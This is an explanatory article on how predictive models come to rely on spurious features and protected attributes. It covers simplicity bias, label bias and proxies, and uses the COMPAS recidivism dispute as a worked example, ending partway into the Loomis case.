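# Spurious features and protected attributes in model predictions, and whether explanations reveal their use

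## What are spurious features, protected attributes and feature attributions?

A predictive model is a computer program that takes facts about a case and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Each fact is called a feature, or input. Developers build the model from past cases, called training data. Each past case has a label, which is the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict. Most of the building is automatic. A learning algorithm searches for any patterns that connect features with labels, and developers don't have to specify which patterns make sense. As a result, models often use inputs that people think should not count.

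*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples that recur in research on this problem. People recognise that a model should not use the word "Chicago" to detect fake hotel reviews, or race to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

The objections to spurious features and protected attributes are different. The usual collection of fake and genuine reviews covers only hotels in Chicago, and the city's name is a sign that a review is fake. That pattern may be useless for detecting fake reviews of hotels in Boston. But if arrests differ by race both this year and next, race may help predict the recorded outcome (often a new arrest, which is not quite the same as a new crime) in both years, and most people would still want it left out.

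### Three senses of "irrelevant"

A feature is statistically irrelevant if knowing it does not improve prediction of the label. "Chicago" does improve prediction in the Chicago reviews, and race may too. If these features were statistically irrelevant, a learning algorithm would be unlikely to pick them up.

The causal sense is stricter. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the technical literature, defines a spurious correlation as an apparent relationship that is a coincidence or comes from an outside variable that affects both things. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tides would not change how bright the night is, so the correlation between them is spurious in the causal sense. But the correlation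 is stable, so a model might predict tides reasonably well from moonlight even though moonlight doesn't cause them.

In the normative sense, an input should not count whether or not it is predictive. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, make this case about race. They cite studies that link race to violence among young people, and another in which disadvantage in the surrounding community explains the link. Even if the correlation is real, they argue, it results from historical discrimination and should not be used to judge whether two defendants are alike. They also imagine two defendants who match in criminal history, sex and age and differ only in race, and a model that rates the black defendant high risk and the white defendant low risk. They assume almost everyone would call that unfair. If the defendants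 instead differed in age, one being 20 and the other 80, it would be much less obvious that different ratings were unfair.

Researchers who write about spurious correlations slide between these senses more than one might expect. Bell and Wang read 287 machine learning papers on the subject and noted why each one treated a correlation as bad. Only 12 papers (4%) gave a causal reason. The most common complaint, in 44%, was that the correlation would not hold in new data. Another 36% objected that the feature was not relevant to the task, 28% that using it does harm, and 18% that a human would not use it. (A paper could count under several headings.)

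Several objections to a model's use of a feature often apply at once. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia-detection model that used a metal token in the corner of the image, which technicians place on the patient during a chest X-ray. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position varies by hospital, no doctor would base a diagnosis on it, and a misdiagnosis could hurt someone. In other cases, only some of the objections apply. Online abuse does target minorities, so words like "gay" have a stable correlation with abusive posts, but a filter that uses the correlation will also flag harmless posts by and about gay people.

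A spurious feature is an input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to what is being predicted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a similar definition in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand, in a model that estimates the patient's age. They add that a subject expert has to decide which connections are meaningful, since the data can't be used to determine this. That decision can be hard, as with the word "Chicago" in hotel reviews. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) point out in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* that people who only imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, where a real guest would name specific places. If they are right, the word carries some real information about lying, but its link to the label also depends on where the hotels happened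 to be.

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics restricts decisions, whether or not it predicts the outcome. Which characteristics are protected depends on the place and the decision. American courts demand the strongest justification when a government treats people differently by race, a weaker one for sex, and a weaker one still for age. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, reviewed the case law, statutes and regulations on tools that predict reoffending. They found agreement that race should not be an input, but disagreement about sex and age. For example, Wisconsin's supreme court held in 2016 that using gender makes such a tool more accurate, which benefits defendants among others, while a New Jersey statute forbids pretrial release recommendations that discriminate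 by gender.

A model that isn't given a protected attribute can still use a proxy, which is a permitted input that correlates with the attribute and can stand in for it. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods.

### Which inputs people accept

Several surveys have asked the public the normative question. Most concern COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for courts in many American states. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 American crowd workers about nine facts recorded for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The workers said whether using each fact was fair, whether it was fair if it made the prediction more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made black people more likely than white people to be rated high risk.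 The table gives the share who answered "fair" for six of the nine facts.

| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it raises accuracy | Fair if it raises racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

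In the row for race, acceptance doubles when using the feature would improve accuracy, though 58% of the workers still refused it. The increase suggests that about a fifth of the workers had objected partly because they assumed that race would not help.

Acting on such judgments lowers accuracy. The same team trained a model on every combination of the nine features, 512 in all. The most accurate was right 68% of the time, compared with 56% using no features, but only 12% of the workers accepted every input it used. A model using only the number of prior offences was right 63% of the time, and 95% accepted it. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a follow-up by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues with 200 workers per feature, found that age accounts for a good part of this gap, since it predicts well and most people dislike its use. It also found that very conservative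 workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and that the liberals' approval fell further when a feature increased disparity.

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of question on the COMPAS questionnaire, none of which asks about race or sex. Among the 196 crowd workers surveyed, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Support was 68% for substance abuse, 46% for personality, 30% for the safety of the neighbourhood, 26% for the criminal records of family and friends, and 21% for education and behaviour at school. For five of the ten inputs, more than half of the workers rejected their use outright, although anti-discrimination law restricts none of them.

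Participants also rated each input on eight properties that might matter:

- whether courts can assess it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether the defendant can choose it
- whether it causes the defendant to break bail
- whether using it traps people in a vicious cycle
- whether using it harms protected groups
- whether membership of such a group causes it

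Relevance mattered most. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for the next strongest property, whether the feature causes the outcome. The two properties related to protected groups had no significant effect. That result may not hold for race, which was not on the list. People may well think about discrimination when asked about skin colour, even if they don't when asked about school grades.

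A single simple formula predicted people's fairness verdicts from their ratings of the eight properties with about 88% accuracy, which suggests that people weigh the properties in much the same way. They differed in the ratings themselves, especially on causal questions, such as whether a feature leads to crime or results from membership of a protected group. So people who disagree about whether an input is morally acceptable can really be disagreeing about its causes or effects.

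The most recent survey shows even less support for using race. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues asked 234 Americans with university degrees which features a recidivism model should take as inputs: 91.5% chose criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. The drop from 21% in 2016 may not be a trend, because both the question and the sample had changed. In the main part of the study, participants saw pairs of defendants with similar records and opposite risk ratings. Those who also saw each defendant's race called the difference in ratings fair 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only criminal history, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Few participants commented on race, but most of those who did said it should make no difference.

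### Reliance and unequal outcomes

A model relies on an input if changing that input alone would change its output. Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance by pasting a spurious feature, such as a hospital tag, onto images that lacked it and counting how often the model switched to the answer associated with that feature. A feature may correlate strongly with a model's outputs without the model relying on it.

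A model can produce unequal outcomes by race without relying on race, though the two are easy to confuse. The usual measure of outcomes is demographic parity, which means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Auditors often express it as the ratio of two groups' rates, where 1 means equality. Suppose a model uses only prior arrests and rates everyone with three or more as high risk. If 60% of one racial group and 30% of another have that many, then 40% of the first group and 70% of the second get the favourable rating, and the ratio is 0.57. The model produces this gap without relying on race, because race is not one of its inputs.

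Now suppose the developers raise the threshold to five arrests for the first group only, and 30% of that group have five or more. Both groups then get the favourable rating 70% of the time, so the ratio is 1 and the model satisfies demographic parity. But the model still relies on race, because changing only the race of a defendant with four arrests changes the rating.

COMPAS is a real case of the first kind of dispute. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues note that race is not among its inputs, yet people still argue over whether its results should be equal across races. European law has separate names for the two problems. Direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is a seemingly neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and it can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate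 and necessary means.

Some dispute this distinction. Nguyen and colleagues cite an argument by Hu (2023) that acting on proxies for race is no different from acting on race itself. On that view, the model that counts only arrests may also be acting on race. The narrow definition of reliance is still practical, because anyone who can run the model can check for it. The two problems may also shrink together. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness*, the models whose inputs most people accepted also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers attributed this to the data, in which the accepted inputs correlated only weakly with race, and warned that the result might not hold elsewhere.

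### Feature attribution and the people who use it

Many models are too complicated for anyone to see what they rely on by reading them. A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each input a score for its contribution. For example, if a model rates a defendant as high risk, a bar chart could show how much each input raised or lowered the rating. Prior arrests might raise it a lot, youth might raise it less, and a steady job might lower it a little. If race is among the inputs, it has a bar too. Attributions for text can use coloured words instead of bars. Lai and colleagues showed people hotel reviews with words like "Chicago" and "my" in red, for fake, and words like "on" and "very" in green, for genuine. Methods differ in how they compute the scores, and so in their faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes.

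How a person can use such a picture depends on the task. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a model emulates people from tasks in which it discovers patterns that people do not know. Recognising a dog in a photograph is an emulation task, and anyone can see that the answer "cat" is wrong, even without an explanation. In discovery tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting reoffending, people do not reliably know the right answer. In Lai and colleagues' experiments on fake reviews, people got about 60% right even after a tutorial, while the models got more than 85%. A person who sees a suspicious bar in a discovery task therefore cannot check it against a known answer, and has to rely on a sense of which inputs ought to count.

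Chen and colleagues sort the people who use explanations into four groups, which want different things from them. Decision makers, such as judges, doctors and loan officers, mainly want to decide each case correctly, so they need to know when to overrule the model. Among the people the model makes predictions about, a patient also wants the correct diagnosis, but a defendant or a rejected borrower may care more about how the model reached its result and whether it made a mistake, because an appeal would depend on that. Developers look for errors so that they can change the model, and they would want to know that a detector relies on "Chicago" before anyone uses it in another city. Auditors check whether the model and its errors comply with the law. For an auditor, a short bar beside race is reassuring only if it means that changing a defendant's race would hardly have changed the prediction.

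## How do models come to rely on inputs that people judge irrelevant?

To train a model, developers choose a formula, called a loss function, that assigns a penalty to each wrong or overconfident prediction. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time to make the average penalty on the training data as small as possible. The algorithm tends to use any input that lowers the penalty, whether it is a shadow on a lung or a metal token in the corner of the X-ray.

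Suppose half the chest X-rays in a training set come from patients with pneumonia. A shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis 80% of the time, meaning that 80% of the pneumonia patients have one and 80% of the others don't. A token in the corner matches it 90% of the time. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the shadow and the token are independent of each other. (All these numbers are invented.)

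A shadow is then four times as common among pneumonia patients as among the others, and a token nine times as common. Many models use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that they can combine such ratios by adding their logarithms instead of multiplying. The weights that minimise the penalty are ln 4 = 1.39 for the shadow and ln 9 = 2.20 for the token. The model adds each weight if the feature is present, subtracts it if absent, and predicts pneumonia if the total is above zero.

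| X-ray shows | Share of images | Log-odds | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and token | 37% | +3.58 | Pneumonia | 97% |
| Token only | 13% | +0.81 | Pneumonia | 69% |
| Shadow only | 13% | −0.81 | Healthy | 69% |
| Neither | 37% | −3.58 | Healthy | 97% |

When the token and the shadow disagree, the model follows the token. It classifies 90% of the images correctly, the same as it would using the token alone, and the shadow affects only its confidence. At a hospital where technicians place tokens at random, its accuracy falls to 50%. A model that used only the shadow would score 80% at both hospitals, but developers who compared the two models on the original data would choose the one that follows the token, because it scores higher there.

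Language models show the same pattern. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of sum for text, the log-odds from the relevant content plus a constant that depends only on how common the spurious feature is under each label. They trained six open models to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, using data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The chance that a model ranked a random paralegal and a random attorney in the right order was 0.988 on test data with the same gender pattern, 0.747 when gender was balanced, and 0.271 when the pattern was reversed, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The same models scored 0.949 on the balanced test after training on balanced data, so the biographies contained plenty of evidence besides gender.

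An ordinary test on held-out data will not catch a model's reliance on a spurious feature, because the feature helps predict the outcome there too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and doing well on data like the training data.

A model doesn't always rely on a correlation in its training data, and models trained on the same data can rely on different ones. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same pairs of sentences to judge whether one contradicts the other. Some patterns in the sentences correlate with the correct answer. For example, the word "never" is more common in contradictions. They had a language model edit out such patterns while preserving the meaning, then checked whether the predictions shifted. BERT relied on nine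 of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six. In a separate task, judging whether a review is positive, they found candidate patterns in the data but no reliance on any of them.

### Features that are easy to learn

Neural networks, models built from layers of simple connected units, can often fit the same data in several ways, and they tend to use the features that are easiest to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made images with a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. Four standard image networks trained on these images used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles between images had no effect on the outputs, while shuffling the digits made the outputs useless. Yet one of these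 networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

The same researchers then made the easy feature less reliable than the hard ones. In artificial data, one feature needed only a single straight dividing line and predicted the right answer 95% of the time. Several others needed a boundary with six pieces but predicted it every time. The networks still used only the easy feature and scored about 95% on new data, though they reached 100% when the researchers removed it. The preference for easy features lowered accuracy even on data like the training data, so error minimisation cannot be the whole explanation.

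These data sets were deliberately extreme. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features can keep some of their predictive power when the simple ones work only for certain subgroups. It also cites evidence that a network may compute the relevant feature but use it little, since retraining only the last layer on suitable data can recover that feature.

The preference also depends on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

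L + N × c

where L is the number of bits needed to state the rule, N is the number of training examples and c is the number of bits per example needed to encode the labels once the rule is known. Suppose a rule based on a spurious feature takes 100 bits to state and 0.5 bits per example, and a better rule takes 1,000 bits to state and 0.2 per example. The spurious rule is cheaper until there are 3,000 examples, and the better rule is cheaper after that.

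Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. When the digit's colour also predicted the answer, networks used colour at first and switched to shape as the amount of data grew. When the images had watermarks, which were more predictive than shape but took longer to learn, networks used shape at first and then switched to the watermarks. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data can therefore reduce a network's reliance on a spurious feature if the feature is easy to learn, but increase it if the feature is complicated.

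A model's tendency to learn easier patterns can also disadvantage a group when there is no obvious spurious feature. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the accuracy gap between two groups can widen even in balanced data if one group's examples are more complex for the model.

### Does a larger model help?

Early results on the effect of model size were mixed. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. They gave extra weight to the rare groups during training, a common remedy. The error rate for the worst-performing group was still 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for the largest ones, although the average error fell as the networks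 grew.

Their explanation is that a large network can memorise individual photographs. It can use gender for most people and memorise the few blond men, which takes less memorising than using hair colour and memorising all the unclear cases. A small network can't memorise enough to do this, so it has to find a feature that works for everyone. Without the extra weighting, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

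Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, looked more closely at training without reweighting, which is the usual situation when developers don't know which groups matter. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group. When the networks had already been trained on another large data set, size often helped. In telling water birds from land birds, a 152-layer network had about 18% less error on the worst group than an 18-layer one. The two papers are compatible, since larger size did harm only with reweighting.

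More recent evidence gives little reason to expect that making models larger will be enough to solve the problem. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on profiles of invented people whose surnames predicted facts such as their birthplace. As they strengthened this link, the models recalled the facts less accurately and answered "I don't know" less often when asked about people who weren't in the profiles. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so the team also tested GPT-5 and three other models on factual questions. These models were more confident, even when wrong, if the subjects of the question and the answer often appeared together in Wikipedia. This is only a rough measure of spurious correlation, since things that are actually related also appear together.

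*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images, using 124 spurious patterns, and found that even the best models often relied on them. Matton and colleagues also had their six models, without any extra training, grade mathematical solutions that each came with a sentence giving a user's opinion. The models' ranking score was 0.948 when the opinions were usually right and 0.113 when they were usually wrong.

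A model's size can change which training data are best. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), small networks had to predict whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even, and the largest number in the list served as a spurious feature. Two-layer networks never learned the true rule when that feature matched the answer 50% of the time, but learned it in 77% of runs when it matched 90% of the time. Single-layer networks did worse with the stronger correlation. This is one artificial task, but it suggests that balanced data are not always safer.

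### Biased labels

If the labels are wrong in different ways for different groups, a model can rely on group membership even when the groups behave identically. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, reoffend. An offence leads to an arrest 50% of the time in group A and 75% of the time in group B, perhaps because police patrol B's neighbourhoods more. The court has data only on arrests, so the recorded rearrest rates are 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% for A and 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% for B. A model trained on these data lowers its error by giving members of B a higher score. If it gives each person their group's recorded rate as a score, and the court treats any score above 25% as high risk, everyone in B is classified as high risk and nobody in A is.

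Testing the model on fresh data won't reveal the mistake, because the new labels also record arrests by the same police. A model that uses the group would score better on this test than one that ignores it. The model that ignores the group would give everyone 25%, which predicts arrests slightly less accurately but has a smaller mean squared gap from the true reoffending rate of 40% (0.0225 instead of 0.025).

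*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a general rule for such cases. Developers should leave out a feature if, after accounting for the other inputs, it correlates with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Neighbourhood can easily be such a feature. Suppose two defendants each have three past arrests, but one lives where police make more arrests. That defendant probably committed fewer offences to collect the same record, and so may be less likely to offend again, but continued heavy policing may still make another arrest more likely. Adding neighbourhood to the model would then improve predictions of arrest and worsen predictions of crime. How well arrests track offending has to be measured in real data, and may differ between offences.

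People who label data by hand can introduce the same problem. Khani and Liang (2020) found in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that human raters had marked the comment "username is gay" as toxic in a widely used collection of Wikipedia comments. A model trained on such labels also learns the raters' prejudice.

### Omitted variables

Group membership can also predict an accurate label if the data leave out something relevant to the outcome. Suppose that in both groups, 50% of defendants without stable housing reoffend, compared with 20% of those who have it. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other lack stable housing, their reoffending rates are 38% and 26%. A model without housing data will use group membership as a substitute. Group membership adds nothing if the model has accurate housing data, but it still helps prediction if those data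 are patchy.

The link between race and youth violence may be partly due to an omitted variable, community disadvantage. The remedy for omitted variables is to measure more of them. Adding inputs does not fix biased labels, because the model may only get better at predicting the biased label.

### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting a protected attribute from the data may not be enough to remove bias. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) makes this point about the risk tools it compares, which don't use race, ethnicity or gender explicitly.

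In the arrest example, suppose we delete group membership from the inputs but keep the postcode, and that 90% of group A live in the north of the city and 90% of group B in the south. The rearrest rate is 21% in the north and 29% in the south, so the model now scores people by postcode. The average score is 21.8% for A and 28.2% for B. Deleting group membership has reduced the gap from 10 points to 6.4, but at the 25% threshold the model still rates 90% of B as high risk, along with 10% of A. It no longer uses group membership directly, but it relies on postcode as a proxy for it.

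If a model has enough proxies for a deleted feature, the whole gap can return. Khani and Liang show this for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The original prediction is θ·z + ws, where s is the feature to be deleted, w is its weight, z is the list of other inputs and θ are their weights. If the other inputs determine s exactly, so that s = β·z, the prediction equals (θ + wβ)·z. A model without s can therefore give every person the same score as before by using the weights θ + wβ. Retraining doesn't always lead to these exact weights, but if s helped to predict the label and there are plenty of data, minimising the error pushes the model towards them.

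Text contains many proxies for attributes such as gender. To change the apparent gender of a person in a biography, Matton and colleagues had to change pronouns, gendered nouns, titles, first names and names in email addresses. Deleting only "he" and "she" would have left most of these cues in place.

### Removing a spurious feature can do harm

In the X-ray example, removing the token lowers accuracy at the original hospital from 90% to 80%, because the shadow alone predicts the label less reliably. Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the remaining inputs completely determine the label.

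Suppose the label is always 2a + 2b, the spurious feature is s = a + 2b, and the only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so its label is 2 and s is 1. Among the weights that fit the data, many learning algorithms pick those with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the resulting model is 2a, which ignores b because b was 0 in training. With s, the model is a + s, since two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. This equals 2a + 2b, which is correct in every case. If the spurious feature had been a − 2b, the same procedure would have produced 2a − 2b, and removing s would have reduced the error instead of increasing it. The effect of removing s therefore depends on whether using it makes predictions more or less accurate in cases that the training data don't cover, and this can differ between groups.

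Khani and Liang found such differences in photographs of celebrities. Their model predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

| People in the photographs | Share | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
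| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removal lowered accuracy by only one point overall, but it lowered accuracy by almost 11 points for people with both lipstick and earrings and raised it by almost 26 points for people with only earrings. Whether that is an improvement depends on which errors matter most.

The team also tested a filter for toxic comments. Hiding 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", lowered its overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", the filter wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, raising accuracy on them by 19 points, but missed many more toxic ones, lowering accuracy on those by 40 points. Hiding the terms did make the filter treat identities more evenly, as the largest gap in accuracy between identity terms among toxic comments shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4.

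These models learned from only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples. In a similar experiment with pairs of digits, removing the feature reduced accuracy less as the researchers added data. They also partly remedied the loss without new human labels, by using the lipstick model to label 50,000 more photographs and training a second model on them without the earrings feature. The second model's overall accuracy was 83.2%, close to the original, but its accuracy for people with both lipstick and earrings was still about 10 points lower than before.

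Removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that used it and earrings to predict whether people wore lipstick, accuracy on people who wore earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

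## Do recidivism models use race?

The commercial tool COMPAS does not take race as an input, but many models that researchers have trained on data about COMPAS defendants do. The two are easy to confuse, and *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* (Hefetz, November 2025) wrongly lists race among the facts that COMPAS uses to compute its scores.

Part of the confusion probably comes from a famous data set. ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, got the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and used the sheriff's classification of each person's race. ProPublica then released the data. *Predicting Crime*, a statistics case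 study, uses the main file, which has 7,214 defendants and 53 columns, including COMPAS scores, age, sex and race.

Anyone can train a new model on this file, with or without the race column. These models usually predict new arrests. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained 512 models, half of them with race as an input. A model with that input may well rely on race, but this wouldn't be evidence about whether COMPAS does.

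Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and now goes by the name equivant, has published the general form of its formulas. The raw score for violent reoffending is

−w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights (w₁ to w₅) are secret. The last three inputs are subscales, each of which combines several questionnaire answers. The software then compares the raw score with those of a reference population and reports a number from 1 to 10. The questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk model has only six inputs and that most items assess defendants' needs.

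If this description is right, COMPAS does not rely on race, because changing only a defendant's race would not change the score. It could still rely on proxies. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point to a question about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage. The answer seems to be a direct proxy for social class and could easily correlate with race.

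### ProPublica's analysis and the developer's reply

ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years. The table shows its results for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
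| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its claim that COMPAS is biased on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk score.

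ProPublica also fitted a statistical model to see whether other facts explained the difference. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests, it found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Its figures imply that a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest has an 18% chance of a higher-risk score if he is white and 26% if he is black.

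In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the finding and claimed to demonstrate "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity means that a given rating is equally likely to be right for each group, and the figures in the last row of the table come fairly close to it. The argument is that a judge needs a high score to mean the same thing for every defendant. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal published by the federal courts, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias.

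The exact arrest rates may be unreliable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important data error in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

### Why the two kinds of equality conflict

Even with error-free data, a tool usually can't satisfy both ProPublica's standard and the developer's. Suppose a tool rates 100 people in each of two groups, and members of group A are more likely to be arrested again.

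| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and had a new arrest | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high risk and had no new arrest | 20 | 8 |

A high-risk rating is right 60% of the time in both groups, so the developer can say it means the same thing for everyone. The tool also misses 40% of the people in each group who had a new arrest. But it wrongly flags 40% of the people in group A who had no new arrest (20 of 50), compared with 10% in group B (8 of 80).

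Now suppose a better tool wrongly flags only 10% of the harmless people in group A, the same rate as in group B, and everything else stays the same. It wrongly flags 5 people in group A, so it rates 35 people there high-risk, and 30 of them, or 86%, have a new arrest. The figure for group B is still 60%. The error rates are now equal, but a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret the rating.

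*Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on the COMPAS dispute, works from the same four counts of right and wrong predictions. Let p be the share of a group who have a new arrest, V the share of high-risk ratings that are right, and M the share of people with new arrests whom the tool misses. The share of harmless people whom the tool wrongly flags is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

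If V and M are the same for two groups but p differs, the share wrongly flagged must also differ, unless the tool's high-risk ratings are always right, which makes the middle term zero. In ProPublica's data, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white ones, so some difference in error rates was almost unavoidable.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) found in the Broward data that meeting earlier definitions of fairness can substantially reduce public safety, while considering only public safety can produce stark racial disparities.

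Unequal error rates don't show whether a model uses race. Rudin and colleagues found that a model whose only input was age, with no data on race or criminal records, was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

### What COMPAS seems to depend on

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from ProPublica's data and some extra court records. According to the published description, only the two age inputs can lower the score. A person with no criminal history and no other risk factors should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If COMPAS subtracts the same amount for each year of age, as the published formula suggests, these lowest scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

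The lowest raw scores for general reoffending form a bent line when plotted against age, falling by about 0.56 points between the ages of 20 and 30 but by only 0.21 between 50 and 60.

This is a problem for ProPublica's statistical model, which sorted people into three age brackets. On the reconstructed curve, a 25-year-old scores about 0.87 points higher than a 45-year-old with the same record, but both fall in the same bracket. Since race correlates with age in these data, some of the model's estimated effect of race may be an effect of age.

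The team then subtracted the age component from each person's score and tested whether race helped predict the rest. Using criminal history alone, their most accurate method had a typical error of 0.521 points for the general score, and adding race reduced it to 0.506. For the violence score, the error fell from 0.452 to 0.443. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. Because race isn't an input, any dependence would have to come through proxies.

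This is good evidence against ProPublica's 45% figure, but it doesn't settle what COMPAS does. The researchers had none of the answers to the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They also had to assume, without being able to check, that people with the lowest possible answers to those questions appear at most ages. They describe their conclusions as hypotheses that only the designers of COMPAS could verify.

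They also found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score after they removed the age component, although Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the risk scores as based largely on it. Perhaps the data were flawed, or COMPAS gives more weight than expected to answers about jobs and education. Some scores may be wrong. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible violence score. Without the formula and the original answers, outsiders can't tell whether someone mistyped a number or the software worked as intended.

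### What a defendant may learn

A Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the assessment when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

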